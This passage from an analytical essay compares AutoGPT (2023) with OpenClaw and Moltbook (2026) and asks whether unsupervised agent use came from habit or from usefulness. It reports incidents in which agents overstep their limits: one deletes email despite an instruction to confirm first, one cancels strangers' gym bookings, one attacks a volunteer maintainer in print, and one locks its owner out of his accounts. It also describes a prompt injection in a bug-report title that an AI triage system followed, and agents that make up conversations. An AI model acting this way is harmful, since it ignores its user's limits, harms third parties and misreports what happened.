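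AutoGPT ran on a model its developers had not trained. Many of the companies selling the agents in the index did not train their models either, and almost all of those agents run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. On HubSpot's platform, for example, the customer decides what an agent does but can't inspect the model, and HubSpot can't foresee every use, so neither is in a good position to test the finished agent.

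Companies may have run tests that they didn't disclose. Staufer and colleagues used only public material and corrections from the companies, and only four companies sent substantive comments. But the lack of safety information has persisted. Casper, Bailey and colleagues had already found in *The AI Agent Index* (2025) that developers described their agents' capabilities in detail but said little about safety.

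### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is the closest thing to a repeat of AutoGPT. Peter Steinberger, a software developer, started the project in November 2025, when it had another name, and made the code public. It runs on the user's own computer and uses a model such as Claude to choose its actions. Users send it instructions through apps like WhatsApp or Telegram. According to Willison (2026), OpenClaw had 196,000 GitHub stars by mid-February, less than three months after the first code appeared. AutoGPT took three years to reach about 178,000.

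Unlike AutoGPT, OpenClaw keeps running in the background and checks at intervals for anything to do. United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* describes it reading files, sending emails, running commands and operating the browser while its owner sleeps. As Krebs on Security (2026) points out, it is most useful with complete access to a person's digital life, so many people gave it their inbox, calendar and chat accounts. James Wilson, a technology editor quoted there, thought a lot of users were "just spinning this up on their laptop" without a virtual machine or any other barrier.

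In late February, Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, told the agent OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her email anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. Her instruction was only text in the model's prompt, so nothing forced the agent to obey it. That was a weaker safeguard than AutoGPT's default approval step, which the model couldn't skip because it was part of the scaffold.

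Security was worse. The security tester Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet, where a stranger could read the owner's passwords and months of private messages. Users could also download "skills", sets of instructions and code for particular jobs, from a public marketplace. Transformer's *Moltbook isn’t an AI zoo. It’s an unsecured AI biolab* reports that hundreds of these skills apparently contained malware disguised as cryptocurrency trading tools.

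Some of the harm reached people who had never chosen to use OpenClaw:

- In January an attacker wrote instructions into the title of a bug report for Cline, a coding assistant. An AI system that sorted Cline's bug reports followed them, and after exploiting several more weaknesses the attacker got a malicious package into an official update. It installed OpenClaw on thousands of computers without the owners' consent.
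- An agent that appears to have been running OpenClaw proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used tool for drawing charts. A volunteer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the change, and the agent published an article attacking him.
- In August an agent was testing a gym's booking site for its owner, who was fourth on a waiting list. It found that it could cancel other people's reservations, tried this on the person who was first, and told its owner that he or she had moved up to third.

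Nobody has counted such accidents, and a few stories can't show how often OpenClaw goes wrong. But they show a kind of harm missing from the known cases of 2023, when users mostly lost time and money.

Some of the old problems came back too. Casey Newton, who tried the agent for the newsletter Platformer, wrote in its *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* that the agent's promise "turned out to be a mirage". People again gave agents impossibly broad goals, as they had with BabyAGI, whose default objective was to solve world hunger. In one reported case, which may have begun as a joke, an agent told to "save the environment" spammed other agents with advice about saving water and locked its owner out of his accounts, until a friend unplugged the computer.

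Agents also still made things up. In January a developer had an OpenClaw agent build Moltbook, a social network where agents post and people are only supposed to watch. One owner found that his agent had posted there about a conversation they never had.

### Whether people changed their minds

Zvi made the same argument about OpenClaw that he had made about AutoGPT. In *Welcome to Moltbook*, written soon after the site appeared, he said it was good that people could see this happening while it was "Mostly Harmless". He thought the experiment would wake people up and show where agents fail. He was certain there would be some harm but expected it to fall almost entirely on people who had knowingly taken the risk. The cases of Cline, Shambaugh and the gym customer count against that expectation.

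He wrote that what had already happened on Moltbook should be enough to show that things wouldn't work out by themselves, and that society had hardly considered what large numbers of interacting agents would mean for policy, security or the economy. He quotes Samuel Hammond, who was grateful that the projects were drawing attention to AI's security problems while the stakes were relatively low.

Zvi hoped in 2023 that AutoGPT would alarm the public about AI. The same argument could be made for agents again in 2026, which slightly weakens the 2023 version. He describes people who had dismissed the dangers of AI until they saw agents on Moltbook complaining about their owners and founding a religion. If AutoGPT had alarmed the public, Moltbook would have surprised fewer people. OpenClaw could do far more than AutoGPT, though, so it gave people something new to be alarmed about.

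In one tweet he reprints, someone uses the overhang argument to blame Moltbook on companies that held back what their models could do, and adds that all this "Should have happened in 24". The tweet is half a joke, but if it is right, a gap between models and agents had opened again after 2023 despite the volunteers' early work.

AutoGPT's critics didn't change their minds. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, told the US Senate in May 2023 that AutoGPT might have drastic effects on security. His *OpenClaw (a.k.a. Moltbot) is everywhere all at once* calls the newer system, OpenClaw, eerily similar to AutoGPT and tells readers not to use it. He thinks AutoGPT did little harm because it was too unreliable for people to keep using. He quotes the security researcher Nathan Hamiel, who described OpenClaw as "basically just AutoGPT with more access and worse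 consequences".

Willison, who had applied normalization of deviance to AI the year before, wrote in January 2026 that OpenClaw was his pick for the software most likely to cause a disaster like Challenger's. So supporters and critics both saw the resemblance to 2023, but it doesn't show that OpenClaw's users were reckless because AutoGPT's had been.

### Habit or usefulness

If the 2023 agents created a lasting habit, people should have kept running agents unsupervised through late 2023 and 2024, even though the agents were disappointing. If people instead delegate because it is useful, the practice should have nearly disappeared and then returned when models improved.

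The available evidence fits the second pattern better. Marcus and Lee agree that people had largely given up on AutoGPT by the end of 2023, but both are commentators looking back. Nobody has published figures on how many people used AutoGPT each month or what share of them turned on continuous mode. Unsupervised use must have fallen as people stopped running AutoGPT, but the evidence doesn't rule out that some of them stayed relaxed about supervision when they tried their next agent.

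The return of agents is better documented. Of the 30 agents in the 2025 index, 24 came out or gained major agent features in 2024 or 2025. This somewhat overstates the surge, because the index covers products that were prominent at the end of 2025, and those tend to be new. At Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar change across the field. A single failed tool call could ruin an early agent's whole run, whereas later systems can check their progress and recover.

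*Claude Code, Claude Cowork and Codex #5*, a March 2026 newsletter by Zvi, quotes Karpathy as saying that coding agents went from basically not working to basically working in December. It also quotes a skeptic who thought the models were no better than two months before and that only the attention had changed. If the skeptic was right, people were following fashion, which is closer to the habit explanation. But a fashion that began in the winter of 2025 can be explained without AutoGPT.

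OpenClaw's origins also point to more recent agents. In Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, Scott Alexander traces it to Claude Code, which he says Steinberger modified into a general assistant. Steinberger had attracted attention in mid-2025 with a post, "Claude Code Is My Computer", about using the agent as his main way of operating his machine. So he had got used to delegating by working with an agent that did what he asked. AutoGPT might have influenced him indirectly by influencing Anthropic's decision to build Claude Code, but nothing published shows that it did.

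One of Anthropic's findings doesn't fit a simple version of the usefulness explanation. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length of the longest Claude Code turns nearly doubled, and it rose smoothly instead of jumping whenever a new model came out. Anthropic suggests that people gradually came to trust the agent and gave it more ambitious work, though the company was also continually improving the product. Habit probably plays a part, but people seem to have formed it while using Claude Code. New users approved actions by hand in most sessions and did so less often as they gained experience. If they had brought the habit from 2023, they would probably have behaved more like experienced users from the start.

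This comparison is suggestive at best. Beginners may have approved actions only because that was the default and they hadn't yet found the setting to change it. Many of them had probably never tried AutoGPT, and Anthropic didn't ask whether they had.

People also stop approving each action because it is tedious, and they would have this reason whatever had happened in 2023. An agent that can work for longer asks for permission more often. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because constant requests were pushing its engineers toward turning off the checks entirely. Zvi, who worries about agents more than most people, wanted an option that would skip nearly all requests.

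The 2023 agents could also have affected the public's expectations without creating a habit. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* reports that its writer expected "yet another disappointing" assistant when a friend recommended the program. This is only one person's reaction, and several years of unimpressive assistants may have caused it. But it fits the idea that AutoGPT's failures taught people that agents don't work, and such low expectations would have made them slower to hand over their passwords.

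A fairer test would compare two groups of developers with equal experience of Claude Code or Codex, one that used AutoGPT in 2023 and one that didn't. If the first group turned off approval sooner, they may have formed the habit in 2023, although people who rushed to try AutoGPT were probably less cautious to begin with. The test would have to use sessions from before August 14, 2026, because since then Claude Code has, by default, not asked new users on most plans to approve each action.
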